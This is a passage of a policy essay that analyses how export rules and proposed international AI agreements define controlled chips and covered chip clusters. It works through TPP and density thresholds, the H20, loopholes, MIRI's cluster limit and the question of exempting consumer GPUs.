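The L4 is a small data-centre chip with less than an eighth of the H100's speed. It is in the upper tier only because of its density, so the density measure catches small, efficient chips as intended.

### The H20 and the difference between training and running a model

The revised limits leave a narrow gap. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 is outside both tiers if its density is below 3.2, which requires at least 750 mm² of silicon. Once the TPP reaches 2,400, the density must be below 1.6, which requires at least 1,500 mm². Standard lithography machines can print a die of only about 858 mm² in one exposure, so a conventional single-die chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more cannot stay outside the limits.

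Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China, has a TPP of 2,368, within 2% of the highest that a single-die chip can have without falling under the limits. Nvidia had to use a nearly full-sized die, about 814 mm², for a chip with 15% of the H100's TPP, which makes avoiding the limits expensive. But the H20 has the same 900 GB/s of chip-to-chip bandwidth as the H100 and more memory bandwidth, because the revised entry restricts neither in a finished processor.

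Memory bandwidth matters because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read essentially the whole of a conventional model from memory. Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and each takes one byte. The chip has to move 70 gigabytes per token:

- H20: 70 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0175 seconds, or about 57 tokens per second.
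- H100: 70 ÷ 3,350 = 0.0209 seconds, or about 48 tokens per second.

The H20 does the arithmetic for one token in less than half a millisecond, so its slow processor hardly matters. For a single user, it is about 19% faster than the H100. This advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the model once for all of them but must do more arithmetic for each additional user. On these idealised figures, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users. In training, where arithmetic is usually the constraint, the H100 could be up to 6.7 times as fast.

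The distinction between chips for training models and chips for running them is also becoming less useful. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem and developers train it on the best ones. Much of the computing goes into generating text, which the H20 does well.

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip matching its memory bandwidth, chip-to-chip bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government did this without changing the limits in 3A090, because US rules let the Bureau of Industry and Security impose a licence requirement by notifying an individual exporter, a power that the 2022 rule extended to supercomputer uses. A treaty could work this way only if its parties let a common body extend its scope at short notice. Otherwise, a chip outside the published limits would remain uncovered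 until the parties agreed on new ones.

### Hard cases

Corvane might sell its 16,000-TPP chip with 85% of the arithmetic circuits switched off, giving it a TPP of 2,400. 3A090 bases TPP on the highest speed theoretically possible, but assumes this is the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. The claimed figure matches the chip's true maximum if Corvane has physically destroyed the circuits, but understates it if Corvane has only locked them in software.

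Software locks are fragile. In 2021 Nvidia limited its RTX 3060 gaming card's speed at cryptocurrency mining, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. A performance density threshold makes the problem worse, because switching off circuits lowers the TPP but not the die area, so the density falls in proportion. An agreement should count a disabled circuit as working unless the manufacturer can show that nobody can restore it.

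The January 2026 rule does a little of this. It requires exporters to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch and to report the chip's peak power consumption at maximum TPP.

AMD's MI325X spreads its arithmetic over eight dies. Each has a TPP of about 2,600, but 3A090 adds them together, for a total of about 20,900. This closes a loophole, since a package of small dies works much like one large chip.

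However, the total includes only dies in the same package. The limits cover four dies with a TPP of 1,500 each if they share a package, because their combined TPP is 6,000, but not if they are in separate packages on one circuit board. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in 2023 that its related entry for computers is also based on the performance of a single chip. Any remedy has to apply to the board or the cluster.

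**Low-precision number formats.** A chip's TPP is the same in every format only if halving the bit length doubles the speed, as it does on the H100. In some designs, the speed more than doubles. If Corvane built a chip that performed 200 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 400 trillion at 8 bits and 1,600 trillion at 4 bits, its scores would be 3,200, 3,200 and 6,400. 3A090 uses the highest score, so a designer cannot lower a chip's score by advertising only the slower formats.

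It also uses the bit length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, so a chip that multiplies 8-bit data by 2-bit model parameters is scored at 8 bits. Both choices make a chip more likely to be covered.

3A090 is weaker on sparsity, which some chips exploit by skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's brochures often quote a doubled speed for models arranged to take advantage of this. If a chip can calculate both with and without skipping, 3A090 counts only its speed without skipping. That avoids inflated scores today, but a designer could build a chip that has modest speed without skipping and is much faster with it, and developers could adapt their models to it.

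Designing a chip that is not a GPU does not in itself avoid the control, because 3A090 also covers TPUs, neural processors, in-memory processors and several other types by name. However, these chips are harder to measure. For example, the entry includes programmable logic chips, whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase. These have no inherent ability to calculate, as a commenter pointed out, so their TPP depends on the best configuration anyone can find.

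Memory bandwidth raises a similar problem. The bandwidth limit in the January 2026 rule counts only traffic to DRAM, the ordinary kind of memory chip. The first processor from the US firm Groq has no DRAM and keeps model data in memory on the die, with an advertised bandwidth of 80,000 GB/s. Its bandwidth under the rule would be zero, compared with 4,000 GB/s for the H20. Its TPP of about 6,000 still puts it in the upper tier of 3A090.

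Counting on-die memory bandwidth would be a poor fix, since nearly every fast processor has small internal memories with very high bandwidth. A better rule would cover any chip that exceeds *either* a TPP limit *or* a DRAM bandwidth limit. This would include the H20 for its DRAM bandwidth and Groq's processor for its TPP.

### Whether the 2023 revision worked

Aarne and Petrie cite 3A090 as evidence that imperfect thresholds are good enough. They take the shift from legal avoidance to widespread smuggling as a sign that the October 2023 revision covered the relevant chips. They do not propose the same limits for an international agreement, but consider them a proof of concept and a starting point.

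The smuggling does show that the revision covered chips buyers badly wanted, because people would not have taken the legal risk if the permitted chips had been just as good. The revision also closed the route Nvidia had used for the A800 and H800.

Legal avoidance continued alongside smuggling. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025, the month in which Aarne and Petrie published their report and the government intervened. The definition had not covered all the relevant chips, since the government needed an individual letter to deal with the H20, the leading chip designed around it.

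How much this damages their argument depends on the purpose of the agreement. If the parties wanted only to limit large training runs that depend on raw arithmetic, the revision did fairly well, since the chip it left legal was several times slower. If they also wanted to know who was running powerful models at scale or training them by reinforcement learning, the revision failed to cover a chip that was good at both. The evidence supports the claim that a technical definition can work if it measures the properties relevant to the rule.

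The more recent US approach is meant to remove the incentive to design a special export model. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review only for chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this as excluding chips designed solely for export. The rule's volume cap has the same effect, because a chip with no US sales has an export allowance of zero.

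That approach relies on a home market, which an international agreement would not have. Its parties could instead make obligations increase more gradually with chip performance. Aarne and Petrie suggest a comparatively low threshold for registering data-centre chips, since keeping a registry costs little. Chips just under the main limit would then only have to be registered, and the parties would at least know how many there were.

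### What a tester can confirm

The best definition uses a property that a designer cannot reduce without making the chip worse at the work the agreement covers, and that a laboratory can check on a sample unit. TPP meets the first condition for training, because nothing makes up for a large loss of arithmetic speed. By contrast, software can make up much of the loss when a designer trims chip-to-chip bandwidth.

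TPP is hard to check by testing. A laboratory can run multiply-accumulates in every format the chip supports and record the fastest result, but this gives only a minimum, since locked circuits might allow more. Programs also rarely reach the theoretical peak that 3A090 uses. If a chip has a theoretical TPP of 5,000 and the test program achieves 85% of it, the laboratory will measure 4,250 and might wrongly place the chip under a limit of 4,800.

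A laboratory can work out an upper limit on a chip's performance by opening a sample, measuring the dies and identifying the manufacturing process. Die size and process together limit how much circuitry the chip can contain. US rules already apply this idea at the factory. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains that foundries and packaging companies must presume that a logic chip made with an advanced process belongs in the upper tier of 3A090 and is meant for data centres.

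One way to overcome the presumption is to show that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, with the foundry or an approved packaging company vouching for the count. The estimate is

transistor count ≈ (transistors per mm² that the process allows) × (die area in mm²).

If a process allows 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a 280 mm² die can have at most 28 billion. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that this figure may greatly overstate the true number. An overestimate does not matter if it is still below the limit. If it is not, the company can use design software to get a closer estimate.

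Transistor count would have flagged the H20. The chip reportedly uses the same die as the H100, with about 80 billion transistors, and disabling circuits does not remove them. But a foundry can also overcome the presumption with a datasheet from an approved chip designer showing that the TPP and density are below the limits, so the designer's own figures can override the transistor count. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) left designers in countries that face a licence requirement with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. An agreement between rivals would need to go further and have a laboratory check the datasheet, whoever designed the chip.

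Performance density is easy to calculate once the TPP is known, because the die area can be measured. It is also the measure that a manufacturer can most easily satisfy by spending more money, since a larger die with the same performance has a lower density.

Memory bandwidth is probably the easiest performance figure to verify. A laboratory can open the package, count the memory stacks, identify their type and time the transfer of data. A software lock could slow the connection, but a software update cannot add stacks. Bandwidth is also hard to do without, since a chip that keeps its model in DRAM cannot generate text faster than it can read the model.

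Chip-to-chip bandwidth is similarly easy to measure, although the laboratory has to look for links that are present but switched off. The laboratory cannot apply the data-centre test by examining a sample, because that test depends on the designer's intentions and the chip's marketing. Two physically identical chips below the 4,800 limit could therefore fall on opposite sides of the line.

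## Drawing the line around systems and clusters

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Together they had the same arithmetic speed as 2,048 H100s, yet the 2022 US limits allowed every H800. Lowering the limit on single chips does not solve this problem, because a buyer can get more computing power by buying more chips. An agreement therefore also needs to limit groups of chips and define what counts as a group.

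### The covered chip cluster

The most detailed definition comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The draft proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, and supervise runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. To enforce these limits, each party would declare its "covered chip clusters" and open them to monitoring.

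A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents. The draft measures capacity by adding up the TPP of the chips, so the limit is 16 × 15,840 = 253,440. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

- they are physically in the same place;
- the bandwidth between separate machines adds up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s);
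- they are networked to work on a job together.

The bandwidth test relies on the fast connections that chips normally need when they train a model together. An H100's own links total 7,200 Gbit/s. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) explains that MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the connections inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre.

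Meeting one test is enough to fall under the definition, so an operator cannot avoid it by slowing the connections between machines in the same room. Nvidia used a similar method to avoid the 2022 chip limits when it slowed the H800's links.

Scher and colleagues deliberately leave the term "AI chip" loosely defined because they see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. They want any group of chips monitored if it could train or run AI models and exceeds the limit. This avoids many of the arguments about chip design, but it means that coverage depends almost entirely on how a cluster is defined.

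### Training spread over many sites

A developer could instead divide a training run among many small sites connected over the internet. The third test already covers this, but MIRI acknowledges that it is hard to enforce, because an inspector who finds one site sees a permitted number of chips, and the operator can deny that they belong to anything larger. To prove otherwise, the inspector needs evidence about machines at other sites.

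Slow connections used to make it impractical to train one model across several sites. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) cite research from Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100, and they expect limits on the connections between chips to lose much of their effect as these methods improve.

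The first versions of MIRI's definition counted only computing capacity. These were the November 2025 draft and an earlier treaty text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In April 2026 MIRI added a memory test, which also covers any cluster with more accelerator memory than 16 H100s:

16 × 80 GB = 1,280 GB.

The memory test hinders secret training because each site has to hold a full copy of the model, so the site's memory limits the model's size. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) explains that a smaller model needs extra training to reach the same performance, which takes more computing. MIRI estimates that the test nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and requires five times as many sites. These estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments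 to untested scales, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

The memory test makes evasion more expensive, but any limit still allows sites just below it. MIRI relies on an initial search for existing chips, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers to find a hidden network. It argues that a secret run would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each, and that somebody would talk. This argument is good for a private company but weaker for a government that can choose its technicians and punish them for talking.

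### The arithmetic behind 16

Scher and colleagues assume that the chips work in 8-bit arithmetic and achieve 50% of their peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, 16 H100s perform

16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second.

The time to reach each training threshold is therefore

- 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or 7.3 days;
- 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years.

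The owner of the largest unregistered cluster could reach the level that requires supervision in about a week, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level. The two years would fall to one if developers learned to train whole models well in 4-bit arithmetic, since a cluster of newer chips with the same total TPP could do twice as many operations at 4 bits. The run would still be illegal, because the draft counts low-precision operations in full.

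The other reasons for choosing 16 are practical. A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to own that many by accident. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares such a set to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

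MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably, which suggests that a threshold that low is already unenforceable by searching.

Critics also object that the limit is lower than it needs to be. The largest training runs have used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take 16 H100s around 2,000 years in 16-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed. Since the resulting models have not caused a catastrophe, an agreement could perhaps allow clusters of 64 H100s. Even if better algorithms made training ten times as efficient, such a cluster would take 50 years to match today's largest runs.

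MIRI replies that the objection uses the wrong target. The draft bans training above 10^24 operations, which is 500 times lower than the objection's target, and 8-bit arithmetic halves all the training times. MIRI set the ban below the current frontier because nobody knows how many operations a dangerous model would take, and because existing models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. It also cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. At the threefold rate, the critics' allowance for better algorithms would last only about two years.

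That rate is also a problem for MIRI's own limit. To keep restricting training to the same degree, the parties would have to divide the limit by three every year, from 16 H100s to 5.3, then 1.8, then 0.6, which is less than a single chip. Scher and colleagues accept this reasoning and use it to justify a ban on research into better training algorithms. Anyone who supports the cluster limit but rejects the research ban therefore has to explain how the limit would work by the third year. Scher and colleagues also say the limit might need to drop to 8, the level that the book described as clearly safe.

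### Applying the definition

The table applies both versions of the definition to seven sets of hardware, each in a single building. It uses published or widely reported specifications.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Accelerator memory (GB) | November 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Two 8-chip H100 servers | 16 | 1,280 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Three 8-chip H100 servers | 24 | 1,920 | Covered | Covered |
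| 16 H200s | 16 | 2,256 | Not covered | Covered |
| One 8-chip B200 server | 18 | 1,440 | Covered | Covered |
| 14 H20s | 2.1 | 1,344 | Not covered | Covered |
| 48 RTX 4090 gaming cards | 16.02 | 1,152 | Covered | Covered |
| Three desktops with 512 GB each | Under 1 | 1,536 or none | Not covered | Unclear |

Two H100 servers have a capacity of exactly 16 H100-equivalents, which the draft neither covers nor exempts. Its definition covers clusters *greater than* 16, while a later article describes the chips that may stay unmonitored as those with a capacity of *less than* 16. Negotiators could easily fix this drafting slip, but it affects a very ordinary purchase. Three servers clearly fall under the definition, and Scher and colleagues list that case among their examples.

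An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but 141 GB of memory, so the memory test lowers the effective limit from 16 chips to 9. For the H20, the test lowers it from 107 to 13, which is sensible if the parties care about running large models.

A fixed limit also becomes stricter for ordinary buyers as chips improve. Parshall puts a single eight-chip server of B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, at about 18 H100-equivalents, so the limit that allowed two standard H100 servers does not allow even one B200 server.

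Gaming cards weaken the claim that crossing the limit is always expensive. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, a third of the H100's, and 48 of them just exceed the limit. At their launch price of $1,599 each, they would cost about $77,000, less than a sixth of the price of 16 H100s. An internet café could own that many. The draft's definition of AI chips includes GPUs and hardware that owners can effectively repurpose for AI, so the café would probably have a covered cluster unless the parties exempt consumer cards.

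The three desktops are the hardest case. Apple has sold the Mac Studio desktop with 512 GB of unified memory, which its central and graphics processors share. Parshall reads the test as counting accelerator memory but not the memory of ordinary processors, and unified memory is both. MIRI describes the test as a limit on "high-bandwidth memory" in its explanation but on "accelerator memory" in the legal text. The desktops have no high-bandwidth memory in the industry's sense of stacked chips, so they would fall within the limit under the first wording but might exceed it under the second. They can hold a large model but would train it extremely slowly, and including them would do little for the agreement.

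Other gaps concern the edges of the cluster. Suppose 20 companies each rent space for one H100 server in the same data centre. Because the servers are in the same place and the definition has no ownership test, together they appear to form a covered cluster of 160 H100-equivalents, although each customer has only eight and may not know the others. The draft could reasonably make the data centre's operator responsible for declaring them, but it does not do this explicitly. It is also unclear whether two buildings on one campus count as the same place.

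The bandwidth test does not specify whether 25 Gbit/s refers to the capacity of the cables or the traffic they carry. The test adds up all the links between machines, so 30 office computers with 1 Gbit/s connections might exceed the limit. Parshall points out that nobody can enforce the limit when the chips are sold, because the buyer decides later how to connect them.

Read literally, the definition could make all these questions irrelevant. It begins with "any set of AI chips" and only then mentions networked clusters, so 17 H100s in 17 different countries would be a covered cluster. That can't be the intention, because the draft elsewhere allows small, unconnected stocks of chips to stay unmonitored. A final text would need to drop the phrase or define what makes chips a set.

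### Cluster limits in other proposals

Most proposals allow far larger clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits of two others. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for clusters above 10^17 operations per second and prohibit those above 10^19. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets a licensing limit of 10^18 and would cap the speed at which developers run AI models at 10^20.

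Comparing the limits requires looking at the training runs each proposal bans. The last column below shows how long the largest unsupervised cluster would take to complete a prohibited run. These times assume that the limits refer to 16-bit speed and that the chips train in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed.

| Proposal | Oversight begins (operations per second) | Number of H100s | Prohibited training run (operations) | Time to reach it |
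|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 | about 100 | 10^27 | about 320 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 | about 1,000 | 10^27 | about 32 years |

MIRI's cluster limit is by far the lowest because its training limit is low, yet it still leaves the smallest margin before a prohibited run. If negotiators kept MIRI's training ban at 10^24 but adopted the 10^17 cluster limit, an unsupervised cluster could complete a banned run in 116 days, or in 12 days under the 10^18 limit.

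The United States briefly had its own cluster limit. Under Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, the government could require reports on clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had networking above 100 Gbit/s, as Ansari recounts. The computing threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Because a cluster had to meet both conditions, an operator could have avoided reporting by keeping its network slow.

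The higher limits are easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10^19 operations per second, because they need large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. This finding comes from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container.

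All three limits in the table are below the size at which satellites can reliably detect a cluster. The authorities would therefore have to rely on owners' declarations, sales records and informants to find clusters near the limit, whichever proposal the parties chose.

### Certifying something that people can rewire

A chip's certificate can transfer with the chip to a new owner, but a cluster's certificate describes how its parts are arranged, which a technician can change in an afternoon.

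Suppose a university has ten of Corvane's data-centre chips, with a TPP of 16,000 each, in one building and eight more on a distant campus. A 10 Gbit/s line connects the two sites, which work on separate projects. Their totals are 160,000 and 128,000, so neither is a covered cluster (leaving memory aside). If the university buys six more chips for the first building, the total there rises to 256,000 and exceeds the limit. If it moves the eight chips into the first building instead, the total is 288,000, which also exceeds the limit. The two sites' totals would also be combined if the university replaced the line with a 100 Gbit/s one, or if it ran a single training job across both sites over the old line.

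A useful certificate would therefore have to record the identity, TPP, memory and location of each chip, and the capacity of every link to other machines. It should also lapse when any of these changes, not just on a fixed date.

Scher and colleagues include much of this in their rules for covered clusters. Each party would submit a register with the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days. Before moving AI chips, it would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, which would stop an owner from reporting working chips as broken and using them elsewhere. Parties could not split up a cluster to escape the definition, or rotate chips between sites to defeat monitoring.

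The notice rule applies to moving chips but not to rewiring them, so rewiring might not appear in the register until the next update. That could be too late, because about 130 H100s connected the day after an update could complete a prohibited run of 10^24 operations within 90 days. To address this, the draft also provides for monitoring what covered clusters compute.

Clusters below the limit have no such backup, and they can become covered without anyone noticing. The university in the example would not appear in the register. Scher and colleagues ask parties only to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales and detect new clusters. They considered registering every chip above one H100-equivalent but decided against it because they expect few such chips to remain outside covered clusters. A certification scheme would probably need the fuller register, since an inspector cannot tell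 that two small clusters have merged if she has no record of either.

Inspectors also need a way to confirm that the wiring matches the certificate. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest cameras, cable inspections, tamper-resistant enclosures and logs that show which chips have communicated. They discuss these measures partly as support for fixed sets, which would build a cluster's boundary into the chips themselves. But a developer could still spread a run over many sets, so they recommend fixed sets only alongside methods that track total computing over time.

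Another option is to monitor the connection between the data centre and the outside world rather than the internal wiring. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes this for checking that an operator has run only declared work. The operator could rearrange its servers without needing a new certificate each time, and inspectors would have one connection to watch instead of thousands of cables. But the method does not address undeclared hardware, so inspectors would still have to check that the building has no second connection and that the operator has no chips elsewhere.

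## Consumer and mixed-use chips

MIRI's cluster limit would apply to an internet café with 48 gaming cards unless the parties exempt consumer hardware. Aarne and Petrie think the parties probably could exempt it, but the exemption's scope is hard to define. Some gaming and workstation cards perform nearly as well as data-centre chips, yet shops sell them individually to millions of people who will never train a large AI model.

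The table uses published or widely reported specifications and launch prices. The laptop figure is the minimum that Microsoft requires for its "Copilot+" label.

| Product | TPP | Share of an H100's TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,840 | 100% | 80 | 3,350 | about $31,000 |
| RTX PRO 6000 workstation card | about 8,000 | 51% | 96 | 1,792 | about $8,500 |
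| RTX 5090 gaming card | about 6,700 | 42% | 32 | 1,792 | $1,999 |
| AI processor in a laptop | 320 | 2% | shared | varies | part of the laptop |

At these prices, the gaming card offers more than six times as much TPP per dollar as the H100. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a think-tank study of whether China could stockpile such cards, estimates the advantage at three to six times. But the gaming card lacks a fast connection to other chips. It communicates through the computer's general-purpose slot at up to 128 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100's own links. IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would be about three times as fast as consumer ones at training large models in 2025, and about five times by 2035.

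An agreement can't simply cover anything with AI circuitry, because that would include laptops, which are much further from the threshold. CSET's *A Growing Yard* explains that designers now build matrix-multiplication units into ordinary central processors, partly because moving data to a separate AI chip takes time.

US export rules don't fully exempt consumer cards either. The data-centre marketing test can exempt only chips with a TPP below 4,800, and both cards in the table are above that. IAPS explains that high-end gaming cards need a licence for China but can qualify for a special exception at the discretion of the Bureau of Industry and Security.

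### The argument for exempting them

Aarne and Petrie consider three options for powerful consumer chips: exempting them, registering them and banning their sale. They favour exemption, provided the parties make reasonable efforts to limit the chips' usefulness for large-scale computing and to stop anyone from stockpiling them. Their case rests on four premises, some stronger than others.

The first is that somebody would notice a large buyer. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors to quickly detect any state or major company using consumer chips on a large scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise expects whistleblowers or state intelligence to expose any large pool of consumer hardware, but notes that cryptocurrency miners have already shown that people can pool computing power.

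Total sales figures would not reveal a buyer who stockpiled graphics cards slowly. Manufacturers shipped 11.2 million desktop graphics cards in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back*, or about 45 million a year at that rate. IAPS thinks a well-resourced Chinese effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. A million cards over ten years would be 100,000 a year, or about 0.2% of sales, too few to notice. But a stockpiler would want the fastest cards. If one card in 50 were in that class (an assumption for illustration), the same purchases would make up about 11% of its sales. Anyone monitoring the market would therefore have to track the top models separately.

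The building that houses a secret cluster of gaming cards is easier to find than the purchases of the cards. Matching the TPP of 100,000 H100s would take about 240,000 RTX 5090s. At 575 watts each, the RTX 5090s would draw 138 megawatts before cooling, compared with 70 megawatts for the H100s. There would also be more than twice as many units to install and repair.

The second premise, that too few consumer GPUs exist for such a stockpile, is the weakest. If the average card has a tenth of an H100's TPP, which is roughly right for the cheaper current models, a year's sales add up to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, compared with a world stock of AI chips that passed 15 million in January 2026. IAPS also found that a determined stockpiler could get enough cards to quickly replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The stockpiler would still be well behind the frontier and would have at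 most about a fifth of the computing power that IAPS expected from China's own AI chips.

Consumer graphics cards are scattered among millions of owners, which protects an agreement. The market is also shrinking. Peddie's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026) forecasts a fall of 9.1% a year to 2028, while shipments of data-centre boards rose 29% in a single quarter. Peddie's *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (2026) attributes the decline partly to AI companies' demand for memory.

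### What a small holding can do

The third premise is that small holdings of chips can't produce frontier models. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever be able to use large numbers of home computers to train a model that is very powerful for its time. They add that better algorithms usually help the largest developers too, so owners of small machines stay behind.

Whether that is good enough depends on what the agreement bans. Suppose an RTX 5090 sustains a quarter of its peak 8-bit speed, about 2.1 × 10^14 operations per second. In a year it performs

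(2.1 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 6.6 × 10^21 operations.

Matching the largest training runs so far, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, would take some 76,000 consumer cards running for a year, and keeping that many working together at a quarter of their peak speed would be very difficult. But MIRI's draft bans runs above 10^24 operations, which 150 cards could reach in a year. Those cards would cost about $300,000 at launch prices and fit in a large room. An agreement that limits only the largest runs can therefore exempt consumer cards altogether, while one with MIRI's limit can exempt individual cards but must still count cards that have been combined into a cluster.

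Training across scattered machines is also improving. The largest successful decentralised run has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, though that run used data-centre chips in different places. If the frontier is 5 × 10^26 operations, the run used about 5 × 10^23, half of MIRI's limit. Pluralis is now training an open model across a mixture of gaming, workstation and data-centre cards, according to the link site Backlist.

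Small owners can also run or adapt models that someone else has trained. Aarne and Petrie accept this, but argue that if secure hardware protects powerful models, malicious actors are unlikely to obtain the models' weights, or parameters. But many developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters fits on one RTX PRO 6000. The argument would hold only if developers stopped releasing dangerous models, and rules about gaming cards cannot make them stop.

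The last premise is that nobody could recall the cards already sold. Aarne and Petrie conclude that if small amounts of computing did turn out to be dangerous, restricting new cards would barely hamper malicious actors, who could use old ones. Police and intelligence agencies would have to deal with those actors either way. This is convincing about existing cards, but the same premise is a reason to restrict future cards sooner, because the parties can't get back an exempt card once a shop sells it. If they think they might want restrictions in ten years, waiting makes those restrictions less effective.

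### Alternatives to a full exemption

**Registration above a certain size** is the mildest alternative. Under MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, an owner would have to register once they had 38 RTX 5090s in one place. This would affect some cafés, film studios and university departments, but almost no households. Registering every card would add tens of millions of entries a year, most of them recording what people keep at home.

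Aarne and Petrie suggest a cheaper check, in which inspectors ask distributors to document that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. If a distributor diverts 1% of its cards to a stockpiler, a sample of 300 has a

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

chance of including at least one of them. The inspector still has to recognise the false paperwork, and a stockpiler could pay students to buy cards one at a time.

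Another approach is to limit what the cards can do. Aarne and Petrie mention a small tax on fast networking or on generality, meaning a chip's ability to run any software its owner likes. A tax on generality could push more of the market toward devices like game consoles, which already run a restricted range of software. People who use gaming cards for video editing, scientific work or their own programs would bear the cost. Limits on networking would be less intrusive, since games run on one machine, but they become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication between chips.

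Under a production cap with trading, an authority would issue permits for a fixed amount of TPP each year, and manufacturers could buy and sell them. Suppose Corvane wants to sell a million gaming cards with a TPP of 3,200 each, for a total of 3.2 billion, but has permits for only 2.4 billion. It could buy the missing 0.8 billion from a competitor and would presumably pass the cost on to its customers. A cap would slow the growth of the stock, but it wouldn't stop one buyer from collecting a large share of it.

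Redesigning consumer cards would make new ones poor at training large models but still good at graphics. Few companies would have to comply, since Nvidia alone had 90% of the desktop graphics card market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to cooperate. IAPS notes that Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some consumer cards, which encourages businesses to buy its more expensive products.

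It is technically difficult to restrict AI on consumer graphics cards without harming games, because graphics and AI both consist largely of multiplying and adding numbers, and modern games use AI models to sharpen images and generate extra frames. Restricting memory capacity and links between cards would pose less risk to games than restricting arithmetic. But people can get around a memory limit. Chinese workshops already refit consumer cards with larger memory chips, according to news reports that IAPS cites.

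### Plan A and the growth of consumer hardware

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines two of these alternatives in Plan A, a scenario it published in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China track AI chips and move them into data centres that both countries can audit. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not listed as a co-author, has described and defended the plan's treatment of consumer hardware.

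According to Alexander, Plan A would leave today's laptops, phones and gaming cards alone. It estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. A government could perhaps commandeer that many, but not secretly. The risk is that if advanced AI set off an economic boom and consumer production multiplied, one buyer might gather the same computing power without attracting attention.

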